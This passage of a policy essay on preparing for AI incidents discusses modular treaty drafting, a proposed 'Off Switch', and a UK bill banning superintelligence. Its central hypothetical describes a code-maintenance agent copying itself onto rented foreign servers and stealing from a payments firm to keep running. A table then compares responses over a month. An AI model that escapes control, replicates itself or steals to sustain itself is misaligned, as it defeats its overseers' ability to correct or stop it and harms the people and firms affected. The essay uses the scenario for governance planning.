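Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting international agreements in sections, so that governments can adopt the parts that suit a particular crisis. Their example is the Montreal Protocol's 2016 amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigeration. American officials had a draft ready years before countries agreed on it. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to build an "Off Switch", the legal and technical means to halt AI development. They favour using it eventually, but people who don't could still support having the option.

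A complete draft can be harder to use. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would prohibit developing superintelligence in the United Kingdom, and UnHerd (2026) reports that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without the government's support. This one would be ready after a serious incident, but if a much weaker system had caused the incident, a ban on superintelligence might do little to address the fault.

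### The first month after an incident

Suppose a software company uses an AI agent to maintain its code. The agent copies itself onto rented servers abroad and steals from a payments firm to keep renting them. Card payments fail in three countries for a day, but nobody dies. The table describes the month after the incident in two imagined versions of the same country.

| Time | Without preparation | With preparation |
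|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | The payments firm assumes it has an ordinary hacker. The agent's developer notices unusual activity but has no duty to tell anyone. | The developer had claimed that the agent could not copy itself. It reports the activity within 24 hours. |
| Days 2–4 | A minister blames a hostile state. Engineers reset the affected systems and erase some of the evidence. | A named official orders the companies to keep their records and suspend the agent's accounts, and alerts her counterparts abroad. |
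| Days 5–7 | A newspaper reveals the agent's role. The developer calls it a faulty setting, and critics call it an escape. | Independent investigators publish what they know and what they don't. The incident meets the threshold for suspending similar agents but not for shutting down every model. |
| Week 2 | Legislators announce several bills, none of which addresses copying. | A committee starts from an existing draft and changes the parts that don't fit the incident. |
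| Week 4 | Payments are working and the news has moved on. Nobody knows whether any copies are still running. | Investigators have traced most of the copies. They also report that two foreign server companies ignored the order. |

A fast response matters most while the agent is still spreading. If it started as one copy and the number doubled daily, officials would face four copies after two days and 512 after nine. The doubling time is invented, but a delay of several days is realistic. In July 2026, OpenAI explained its role in the attack on Hugging Face five days after Hugging Face had reported the intrusion, even though OpenAI chose to come forward.

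The prepared country does better partly because the agent is weak. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. Preparation also doesn't guarantee that a law passes in week 8, after the developer's lobbyists have had time to respond.

Eli Lifland's 2022 estimates, which put the overall chance of success at about 0.7 per cent, give a rough idea of how much preparation could achieve. Preparation mainly affects two of his factors, the chance of having a good plan and the chance of carrying it out. Raising both to 80 per cent would increase the overall chance to 2.4 per cent, but even raising both to 100 per cent would increase it only to 3.75 per cent, because he doubted that such a plan would change the outcome. Someone who shares that doubt has reason to put more effort into finding a plan that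 would work against the greater danger than into carrying out existing plans faster.
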